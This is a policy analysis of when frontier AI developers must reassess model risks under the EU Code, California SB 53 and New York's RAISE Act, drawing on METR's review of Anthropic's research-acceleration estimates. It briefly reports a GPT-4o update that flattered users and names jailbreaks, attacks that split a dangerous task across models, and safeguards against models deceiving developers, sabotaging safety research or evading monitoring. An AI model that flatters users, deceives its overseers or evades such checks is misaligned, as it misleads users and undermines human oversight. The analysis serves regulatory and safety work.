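Sometimes the evaluation method was too weak from the start. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Two errors also made the risk look smaller. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

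METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Under the EU Code, a signatory in Anthropic's position would have to consider whether its justification needed replacing, even though its conclusion was right.

### Changes in the world and the search for them

A risk assessment contains assumptions about attackers and their targets. The Code lists the "offence-defence balance", including the number and capability of malicious actors, among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also lists the vulnerability of whatever the model might affect. If criminals develop a new attack that needs only the kind of help a model already gives, the risk from that model rises immediately.

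The release of a stronger rival model could raise or lower the risk. A signatory could argue that attackers will now use the rival model, so its own adds less danger. But attackers can combine models, for instance by using a poorly protected one to break a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions for a better protected one. A signatory that had assumed attackers would use only its own model would need to reconsider that assumption.

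Measure 3.1 requires signatories to look for this kind of evidence, which the Code calls "model-independent information". Suggested methods include literature reviews, studies of what other models on the market can do, incident databases, interviews with experts and forecasts of trends such as algorithmic efficiency. Signatories choose a breadth and depth of search appropriate to the risk and use the results to design their own evaluations.

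The Code is less clear about how often to search. Measure 3.1 is part of the full assessment process, and Measure 1.2 does not list it among the tasks signatories must carry out continuously. Monitoring after release focuses on the model itself, so it would probably detect a new jailbreak but could miss a cheaper way to make a toxin. A signatory could therefore review the literature thoroughly before launch and not look again until something else reopened the assessment.

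That would be hard to defend under the recital on continuous assessment, but Measure 1.2 of the Code should have stated this explicitly. A monthly search by one specialist would cost little compared with a full reassessment.

### State of the art in the EU, industry consensus in the states

The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means what providers of models with systemic risk accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. A university group could therefore advance the state of the art with a method that no AI company has adopted, and signatories cannot ignore that method just because their competitors still use an older one.

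Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, and a recital allows less advanced methods only where they can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This exception makes sense for a model that fails even simple questions about pathogens, because a slightly better test is unlikely to make it look dangerous.

California and New York set a lower standard than the EU Code. The first of the ten subjects in a developer's framework is how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The last of these is close to what the EU Code calls best practice, one level below the state of the art. A new evaluation method would become relevant only after much of the industry had accepted it, and companies that dislike its results have little reason to accept it quickly.

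Even then, the developer only has to describe how it incorporates the practice into its framework. Unless it committed to do otherwise in the framework, the developer could replace an outdated test at its yearly review and use the new one only on future models.

The yearly study by California's Department of Technology would not change this, because it concerns legal definitions rather than assessments. If the legislature followed a recommendation to change the computing threshold, the law would cover different models, but it still would not require developers to redo assessments that had become unreliable.

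### METR's findings on research at Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of outside research contradicting a developer's assessment concerns the speed of AI research. If models help build their successors, capabilities could grow faster than researchers can develop safeguards. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets the threshold for this at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", as quoted by the technology news site SiliconANGLE.

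In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold. AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident than before, partly because models scored so close to the maximum on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer show further progress.

Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

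METR saw the private version during an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

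The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the company's more recent progress. The table shows its main estimates, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Each estimate is a multiple of Anthropic's earlier rate of improvement. For its overall judgment, METR measured that earlier rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

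| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Growth in a combined benchmark score | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same score with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. The evidence is too uncertain to distinguish that from a doubling. Anthropic's researchers were also already using AI tools before October 2025, so the multiple could be higher if the baseline were a time before AI sped up their work.

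Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Better public tests may not settle the question either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded later that month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

On 10 November, less than three months after its August report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Under its policy, an acceleration counts if the company observes or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. So it did not accept that its August conclusion about existing models had been wrong.

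### Whether these findings would compel a reassessment

Under the EU Code, METR's findings most clearly affect a signatory's Framework. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. If a company had expected such a model in 12 months at the old pace, doubling the pace would reduce the estimate to about six months. Signatories must keep these estimates up to date and use "best efforts" to gather relevant information after a model's release.

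Whether a particular model needs a full reassessment would depend on the reasons in its Model Report. Research acceleration is relevant because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. The Code also lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as a possible cause of loss of control. Anthropic's Model Reports are not public in full, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight Anthropic gave the threshold.

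If a signatory had justified a model's risk by arguing that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research, METR's findings would give it reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer held. A private estimate like Anthropic's might have done so as early as August. METR's agreement that the risk was low would not remove the duty to redo the assessment. But if the signatory had relied mainly on evidence that the model could not evade its monitoring, a faster pace of research might not change the assessment much.

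Anthropic's November statement is weaker grounds for reassessing its existing models, since it concerns what future models will do, and those models will need their own full assessments before release. The grounds would be stronger if Anthropic had listed the threshold in a current Model Report as a condition under which its justification would fail, because Anthropic would then have announced that the condition had been met.

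Under SB 53, neither finding would require Anthropic to redo its risk assessment unless the company had promised to do so in its separate compliance framework. New York's law was not yet in force in November, but the result under it would have been the same.

California could ask whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading, given the doubts in the private report. That case would be hard to win, because the public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate and METR agreed with the company about the level of risk. But readers would have understood the uncertainty much better if Anthropic had published its sentence about plausibly exceeding two.

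### New York's advice to banks

Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that New York's financial regulator, in advice on keeping up with cyber threats, told banks and insurers that major market developments can require them to update their risk assessments, and gave the launch of powerful new AI models as an example. This is more explicit than the state's AI law is with developers.

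After such a launch, criminals may have a better tool for breaking into a bank's computers, even if the computers themselves have not changed. The regulator therefore treats a change in the outside world as a possible reason to reassess. It also revises what it asks of firms. *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the regulator now wants firms to identify where several critical functions depend on one provider, a request that was not in its earlier guidance on vendors.

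From January, the Department of Financial Services will supervise both banks and, through DIGIT, AI developers. The banks may have to update their assessments when a powerful model comes out, but the statute does not require developers to do so when a competitor releases one.

There are reasons to treat banks and AI developers differently. A bank can often update a cyber risk assessment without a month of specialist testing, and the advice is only that a new model *can* require an update. But DIGIT could give developers similar advice without ordering any tests, by listing the outside developments it expects a "detailed" framework to address, such as a new attack method or evidence that a common test is unreliable. Developers could still choose how to respond, but they would find it harder to leave those developments out.

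### Whether reassessment would become permanent

The fifth ground could seem unworkable because researchers constantly publish new ways to test and attack models, and a company that started a full reassessment after each one would never finish.

The Code avoids most of this by requiring reassessment only when the effect is material. Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of laboratory questions, and the company's next risk tier begins at 50%. If a quick trial of a new prompting method raises the score to 41%, the company can record the result without reassessing, but if the score reaches 60%, it has to reassess. If an assessment is already under way, the company can add the new method to it instead of starting again.

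This reply has a limit, because a company cannot tell whether an advance is material without looking at it. In a fast-moving field, the company would indeed have to keep running quick trials indefinitely. That seems a reasonable burden for a company selling one of the world's most capable models.

If material advances arrived every two months, the company's assessments would be reliable for only about two months, whether or not it acted on the advances. To make them last longer, the company could leave a wider safety margin, so that fewer discoveries would use it up, or limit who can use the model. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to take account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". In August, Anthropic raised its risk ratings in two of four areas, according to ai.rud.is, although neither went above "low". A signatory with that record should leave a wider margin in its next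 assessment.

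## Fixed review dates and event-driven reassessment

A wider safety margin keeps a risk assessment valid for longer, but a company cannot know in advance how much longer. Fixed review dates avoid this problem because a review or update is due after a set interval, whether or not anything has happened. The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all set such intervals, though most of these apply to something other than a model's risk assessment.

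### What each interval renews

The EU entries in the table come from the Code by Samwald and colleagues, and the state entries from the New York State Senate text and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Rules | Interval | What the developer renews |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | At least every 6 months | Model Report for its most capable models, after the full assessment process |
| EU Code, Measure 1.3 | Every 12 months | Framework assessment |
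| EU Code, Appendix 4.3 | At least every 6 months | Check on which people and software can reach unreleased model weights |
| EU Code, Measure 9.3 | At least every 4 weeks | Report on a serious incident that is still unresolved |
| California and New York | At least once a year | Review of the frontier AI framework |
| California | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use |
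| New York | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the oversight office agrees to | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use |
| New York | Every 2 years | Disclosure statement |

Only the six-monthly Model Report update requires a developer to assess a particular released model again. A yearly framework review does not have to involve testing any model, and the internal-use summaries cover only whatever assessments of that use the company has made.

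The EU's six-month and 12-month intervals match the periods covered by Model Reports and Framework assessments, so each is due again at about the time its forecast ends. A Model Report must outline how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, while a Framework assessment covers the next 12.

Some of the intervals have less clear starting dates. Under the EU Code, the 12 months run from when the signatory places "the model" on the market, so a company with five models has five possible dates. One Framework assessment covers all of its models, so the earliest date is the safest to use. The state laws don't specify when the yearly review period starts. If "once per year" means once in each calendar year, a company could review its framework in January 2027 and again in December 2028, almost two years later.

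New York's disclosure statement, the registration due by 1 January, is not a risk assessment. The developer must renew it early if the model changes ownership or the information in the statement changes materially. A company that goes public would probably have to refile, because private companies must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while public companies must name only those with 50%. Discovering that a model can help design pathogens would not affect the statement.

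A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. Missing any other date in the table does not by itself trigger such a ban. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

### How far the six-month exemptions reach

Measure 7.6 requires six-monthly updates only for models "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". Even for those models, a signatory can skip an update if any of the following is true:

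- The model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since the last report or update.
- The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The exemption for unchanged models does not contain the word "materially", so even a minor change can disqualify a model. The exemption also has no time limit. A company could keep the same weights, tools and computing budget for two years and never owe a six-monthly update, even if attackers invented better jailbreaks and criminals found new uses for the model during that time.

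The Code describes elicitation as a way to measure capabilities accurately, which suggests that a better prompting method reveals an ability the model already had. If so, only the event-driven part of Measure 7.6 would require an update. A regulator might argue instead that the new method changes the model's capabilities, since people can now get more out of it.

The words "and/or" could also let a company that had added ten tools claim the exemption because the model's propensities had not changed. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, so the exemption should apply only if none of the three has changed.

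The exemption for a coming successor depends on when the company plans to release it. Suppose an update is due on 15 December, and the company skips it because it plans to release a better model on 10 January. If the launch slips to March, the company no longer meets the exemption's condition and the update is overdue. The Code has no rule for this case. A careful company would begin the update as soon as it knew the launch would miss 15 January. If the launch goes ahead on time, the older model may drop out of the most capable group, and the company may never have to do the skipped update.

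One of a company's most capable models can still qualify as "similarly safe or safer", because the reference model can be another of the company's own models with equal scores. The reference model can also come from another developer, if the signatory has all the information it would need to fully assess that model, including the weights. This exemption will mostly help companies some way behind the frontier and companies that sell two versions of nearly the same model.

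Because of the exemptions, the six-month date matters mainly when a company has made many changes that each seemed too small to need an update, or when it has overlooked or misjudged a large change. If the company deliberately made a material change to the model, it already had to reassess before releasing the change. It is exempt if nothing about the model has changed.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

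A company covered by both state laws would probably prefer to write a single internal-use summary. Davis Polk notes that New York must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule, so New York's decision may in practice also determine how often the company reports to California. The company could still choose a slower schedule for California.

Three months can be longer than the whole period in which a company uses a model internally before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, but that these periods have since shortened. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Suppose a company sends its summary on 1 April, starts using a new model internally the next day, and releases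 it six weeks later, on 14 May. The next summary would not be due for another seven weeks, so the state would first read about the risks of the model's internal use after the public already had the model.

Delaney and colleagues propose a remedy that combines dates and events. Their guide offers a single standard for internal-use reports under all three sets of rules and deliberately goes beyond the legal minimum. A developer would ask three questions:

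1. Does the internal system pose a higher risk than any model the developer has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes its aims harder to check.
2. Has the last safety case failed? A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If it has failed, the developer sends the regulator an update within 14 days, covering either the whole case or only the part that changed.
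3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends a quarterly report, which can closely resemble the previous one if little has changed.

The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up. Under the guide, a single new tool or a revised system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) is too minor to bring a system into scope. But internal models change constantly through short-lived variants, and after three months the result may be much riskier than the system the developer assessed.

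The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so an update due within 14 days could not include new tests of that standard and would have to rely on quick tests, existing results and argument. Such an update is still useful to a regulator who needs to know promptly that a safety case has failed, but the developer should follow it with full-length evaluations if the failure concerns a dangerous capability.

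The proposal also measures an internal system's risk by how much it adds to the risk from publicly available ones. This is a fair way to decide which systems deserve attention first. But as public models become more dangerous, the same internal system will seem less risky, even if the developer's safeguards have not improved. A regulator comparing quarterly reports would need to know whether the system had become safer or public models had become more dangerous.

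### A calendar for one developer

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and sells one frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, in the EU, California and New York. On 1 January 2027, it approves and publishes a single safety framework, sends both states an internal-use summary, and files its New York disclosure statement.

The developer releases the model on 1 February. On 15 June, it releases a version with further training and new tools. This version counts as materially more capable under the EU Code and as substantially modified under the state laws.

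| Date | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Framework approved, with a copy to the AI Office by 8 January | Framework published; internal-use summaries; New York disclosure statement |
| 1 February | Model Report, after the full assessment process | Transparency report |
| 1 April | | Internal-use summaries |
| 15 June | Updated Model Report, after the full process | New transparency report |
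| 1 July | | Internal-use summaries |
| 1 October | | Internal-use summaries |
| 15 December | Six-monthly Model Report update, unless exempt | |
| 1 January 2028 | | Yearly framework review; internal-use summaries |
| 1 February 2028 | Framework assessment | |
| 1 January 2029 | | New York disclosure statement renewed |

Without the June release, the first six-monthly update would have been due on 1 August. On the most natural reading, the June update restarts the interval, because the Code calls for an updated report "at least every six months" and the exemption for unchanged models covers the period since the last report "or update thereof". If the developer then changes nothing before 15 December, it owes no update on that date either. Releases would then have triggered all of the model's full assessments in 2027.

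The EU and state duties coincide on the two release dates because all three sets of rules require reports for releases. The fixed dates differ, but the developer can bring some closer together. It can wait at most twelve months for a Framework assessment, so it could do it a month early, alongside the state review due on 1 January 2028. It could also draw on the December Model Report for the January internal-use summaries, since a Model Report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

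### One document for several duties

A single framework can meet all three sets of rules if it covers the states' ten subjects and everything the Code requires. OpenAI already uses one public document for California and the EU, although it must also give the AI Office the full text of the Framework.

A redacted Model Report with a few added facts, such as the supported languages, could serve as a transparency report in California and New York, because both states allow the report to be part of a larger document. A typical transparency report would have far too little detail for the EU. A Model Report must include every evaluation result relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

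The Code reduces duplication by letting signatories refer to information they have already given the AI Office in another report. A company could send the Office its internal-use report and cite it in the Model Report. It could also write one Model Report for several models if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others. Delaney and colleagues suggest putting details about insider threats in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use a public description of the company's access controls to get around them.

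The New York disclosure statement has to remain separate. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent of the six-monthly Model Report update, so the developer in the example could finish a full reassessment in December and publish nothing about it in either state.

### The arguments for dates and for events

The argument for fixed dates has five premises:

1. Some important changes are too small to notice one at a time, and a company may miss others entirely.
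2. An event trigger works only if someone notices the event and judges that it matters.
3. A company that relies only on event triggers will therefore sometimes keep selling a model after the reasons for accepting its risks have failed.
4. A reassessment on a fixed date would discover some of these failures.
5. Discovering them is worth the cost of the scheduled reassessments that find nothing.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o passed the company's tests before users found that it flattered them. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off for some of its contractors for eleven months, so a six-monthly review date must have fallen within that time.

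The fourth premise is weaker because a scheduled review finds a failure only if someone examines the part that failed. The same lapse is an example, and Anthropic later had to raise the risk rating in its scheduled report of February 2026. Reviews also tend to become routine. A team that has reached the same conclusion three times will be tempted to copy most of the previous report, particularly since the EU Code allows it to reuse results that are still appropriate.

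Two rounds a year, each lasting the suggested minimum of 20 business days, would occupy testers for at least 40 of roughly 250 working days. That is a serious burden if they repeat everything, but a much smaller one if they carry over valid capability results and concentrate on the safeguards, the model's actual use and developments outside the company.

The case for relying on events alone has four premises:

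1. A reassessment is useful only if something relevant has changed since the last one.
2. The company knows its model well and will usually notice such a change.
3. It will judge fairly whether the change is material.
4. Scheduled tests take specialists away from models that need their attention more.

The first premise does not account for assessments that were wrong from the start, which a scheduled review might correct. A company may find the third premise hard to satisfy, because it would have to pay for the reassessment and might then have to restrict a profitable product. Even an honest team can convince itself that a small decline in a filter's performance does not matter.

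Event triggers have a large advantage in speed. A company that detects a broken filter can start testing the same day. If reviews are instead held every six months, and a damaging change is equally likely to happen on any day, it will wait three months on average for the next review. If it happens just after testers have begun a month of scheduled work, they may not examine it for about seven months.

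Fixed review dates and event triggers fail in different circumstances, so a developer needs both. The right balance depends partly on why the developer considers the model safe. Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model lacks the ability to do harm to weaken first, as models become more capable. Frequent scheduled reviews suit this argument because a model's abilities can grow through a long series of minor updates. The argument that monitoring and access controls would stop any harm is strongest when the developer regularly tests those controls by attacking them. A confirmed failure of a control should prompt an immediate reassessment.

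A fixed date is also easier for an outsider to apply, because a regulator can compare two dates without deciding whether a change was "material". The three EU exemptions make this somewhat less simple.

### What industry asked for

The final Code matches much of what the industry submission on the second draft sought on fixed dates, though the submission may not have caused the changes. The submission opposed six-monthly reporting on frameworks, and the final Code requires a Framework assessment only every 12 months. The signatory need not send the result to the AI Office, which automatically receives only the Framework and its updates.

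The submission also proposed letting companies decide when to update Model Reports. The final Code still sets a fixed date, but only for a signatory's most capable models, and it adds the three exemptions.

The longer interval for frameworks does little harm because events can still trigger a Framework assessment sooner. Companies also often revise their frameworks without a deadline, as Anthropic has done with its voluntary policy.

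The exemption for unchanged models is harder to justify by cost. If the model hasn't changed, the company can reuse most of its capability results, so an update would be fairly cheap. The company would mainly need to retest the safeguards against current attacks, check how people use the model, and reconsider its estimate of harm. The exemption lets the company skip these steps, even though they cover the parts of an assessment most likely to become outdated while a model stays the same.

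### Six months at the pace of 2026

In 2026, some models spend less than six months at the top of a company's range. A six-month review interval may have been natural when companies released one major model a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and announced Mythos Preview, a new class of model with advanced abilities in cyberattacks, on 7 April. A six-monthly update for Opus 4.6 would not have been due until August.

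By then, it was unclear whether Opus 4.6 still counted as one of Anthropic's most capable models on the market. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make it generally available. If supplying those partners counted as placing it on the market, Anthropic could have argued that Opus 4.6 was no longer in the top group. The plural in "most capable models" suggests a less strict test. A sensible reading would include the best model available to ordinary customers and any model that leads the company's range on one of the four specified systemic risks.

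On a narrow reading, a company that releases more capable models often enough would never owe a six-monthly update. Suppose it releases one every four months, on 1 February, 1 June and 1 October. The February model's update would be due on 1 August, but by then the June model would be the company's most capable. The June model's update would be due on 1 December, after the October model had replaced it. Each new model would get a full assessment before release, but the older ones would stay on sale without a scheduled reassessment.

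If a company has shown that the risks of its most capable model are acceptable, an older, weaker model should be safer still only if its safeguards are at least as good. Companies often give their newest models stronger filters, and an attacker who cannot get past those may find the February model nearly as useful and its filters much easier to bypass. A better rule would keep the six-month date for every model on sale unless the company could show that a newer, fully assessed model was at least as capable and had no stronger safeguards.

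## Whether anyone could tell that a reassessment was missed

When a developer skips a reassessment, the model stays on sale with no visible change. To notice, an outsider must know which events require a reassessment, whether one of them happened, and whether the developer then reassessed the model. Regulators can usually read which events require a reassessment, but most of the evidence about what happened and how the developer responded is in the company's own files.

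### What regulators and the public can see

| Information | AI Office | State authorities | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text, with a record of each change | Published version | Published version in the states; in the EU, a summary where necessary |
| Report on a particular model | Full Model Report | Published transparency report | Transparency report in the states; in the EU, a summary where necessary |
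| Risk from internal use | Relevant parts of the Model Report | Confidential summaries | Nothing required |
| Reportable incidents | Confidential reports | Confidential reports | Yearly anonymized figures in the states |
| Test results, jailbreak records and misuse logs | On request | By subpoena | Nothing required |

The AI Office can compare a company's reasons for accepting a risk with later events, but it learns of many of those events only from the company. In California and New York, anyone can read a company's framework, but nobody outside the company automatically gets an unredacted copy. Under the New York State Senate text, companies do not yet have to send their frameworks to DIGIT, though DIGIT may consider requiring this.

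A company could redact a trigger for reassessment, such as the test score at which it considers a model dangerous, and readers then couldn't tell that a model had passed that score. That redaction would be easier to justify than hiding the number of days allowed for a retest, which the company would struggle to call a trade secret. California and New York both require the company to keep the unredacted text for five years, which gives an attorney general time to demand it.

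In both states, incident reports and internal-use summaries go to one agency (California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's DIGIT), but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. DIGIT must consider passing reports on to the attorney general "as appropriate". According to the text on AGORA, California limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. An attorney general might therefore not know that another state agency holds relevant evidence.

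### Powers and penalties

The AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient (Article 92), and require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. Giving incomplete or misleading answers is a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission could fine a company for concealing a jailbreak even without proving that a reassessment was due.

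California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and its law creates no right for private parties to sue.

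Both penalty sections cover only large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but neither section sets a penalty for failing to do so.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion could save $500,000 by skipping a reassessment, and it estimates a one-in-five chance of being fined. In California, the expected fine for one violation is at most $200,000, so skipping the work is cheaper. In the EU, the maximum fine is €300 million, so the expected fine could be as much as €60 million. These figures leave out bad publicity, which may worry the company more than a state fine. Total state fines could also be higher if a court treated each model or each month of delay as a separate violation, a question neither state statute addresses.

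### Proving a missed reassessment under the EU test

If the AI Office suspected that a signatory should have reassessed a model after a jailbreak, it would need to establish five things:

1. **Reliance:** the Model Report relied on the safeguard that failed.
2. **Failure:** the jailbreak worked on dangerous requests.
3. **Awareness:** the company knew this, and since when.
4. **Materiality:** the failure materially undermined the company's reasons for accepting the risk.
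5. **Delay:** a reasonable time passed without an updated report.

Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission would also have to show that the missed reassessment breached the Act, most likely Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. To fine the developer, it would have to show intent or negligence as well.

The Office can establish reliance from its own files, and it will know whether an updated report has arrived. Awareness is harder to prove because the evidence is in internal messages, bug reports and investigators' notes. Experts would probably disagree about materiality, and the company knows the model better than the Office does.

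The Office can at least ask a company why it decided not to reassess. A signatory with no record of considering a jailbreak that its staff knew about will struggle to argue that it made a reasonable judgment.

### Proving a missed reassessment under a company's own trigger

A state case can be much simpler. If a company promises in its framework to retest a model within 30 days of confirming a jailbreak, the state has to show only that the company missed the deadline, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone was negligent.

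But the state must first prove that its law covers the model. Revenue is usually easy to establish. Companies seldom publish how much computing they used for training, though, so the state may need a subpoena to learn whether it exceeded 10^26 operations. The state must also prove which version of the framework applied on the day of the event.

The word "confirming" also makes the trigger depend on the company's own actions. If staff receive a credible report of a jailbreak but never finish investigating it, they have arguably not confirmed anything. A promise to retest after receiving credible evidence would be harder to avoid.

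If the framework instead commits the company to a reassessment whenever a model's risk "changes materially", the state has to prove that the change was material and that the company was aware of it. The AI Office would have to prove much the same, but it would have a Model Report explaining why the company accepted the risk, which the state would not.

### When a false statement is easier to prove

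A prosecutor could also use the states' ban on materially false or misleading statements. Suppose a large developer's website says it has met every commitment in its framework, although a promised retest is two months late. The good-faith exception protects the company only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely believed the claim but never asked the safety team, the statement might fail the reasonableness requirement. The company would have a much better defence if the executive had asked and the team had given a wrong answer.

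The ban on false statements does not help when a developer says nothing about whether its assessments are current. A state could change this by requiring each developer to sign a yearly statement that it has acted on every trigger in its framework. That would cost little, and a false statement would itself be a violation.

### How much the frameworks let outsiders check

Outsiders can tell that a company has broken a commitment only if the commitment is specific enough to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded what twelve companies committed to in their frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for every score.

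Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
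| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for significant actions. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and without a changelog, readers could not easily tell whether a revision was sensible or a retreat from earlier commitments. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, so under their published frameworks, nobody inside the company was responsible for checking whether staff had kept the commitments.

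The scoring standard comes largely from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and another group might weight the criteria differently. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment and that companies may do more, or less, than their documents promise. Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it met a third of its legal duties, because the state laws require far less than the study's criteria. The scores also predate January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since published new documents.

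The low scores do suggest that enforcement will be difficult, because if readers cannot tell from a text whether a company has kept a commitment, a prosecutor with the same text will have trouble too.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how outsiders can find a possible violation of SB 53, although it concerned safeguards rather than a missed reassessment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the complaint, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

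GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

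OpenAI's reply has two weaknesses. The company clarified the disputed wording only in the safety report it published with the model, though it could have done so earlier. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

Still, a violation would be hard to prove. OpenAI could have lawfully narrowed the requirement before release, and it might argue that it did so in the safety report. The state would also have to prove that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI listed three models above that threshold in May, and GPT-5.3-Codex was not among them. In its reply, as Nolan reports it, OpenAI does not argue that the model falls below the threshold.

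No outcome of the Midas Project's complaint is on the public record. The group could make the complaint because OpenAI had published both the rule and a report on the new model, and because the release was public. If OpenAI had failed to reassess a model already on sale, outsiders would have had neither a release to prompt a comparison nor a new report to compare with the framework.

### Investigations and lawsuits by December 2026

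The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

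The Commission then became more forceful in public. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents. Coverage up to early December mentions no fine or order to redo an assessment.

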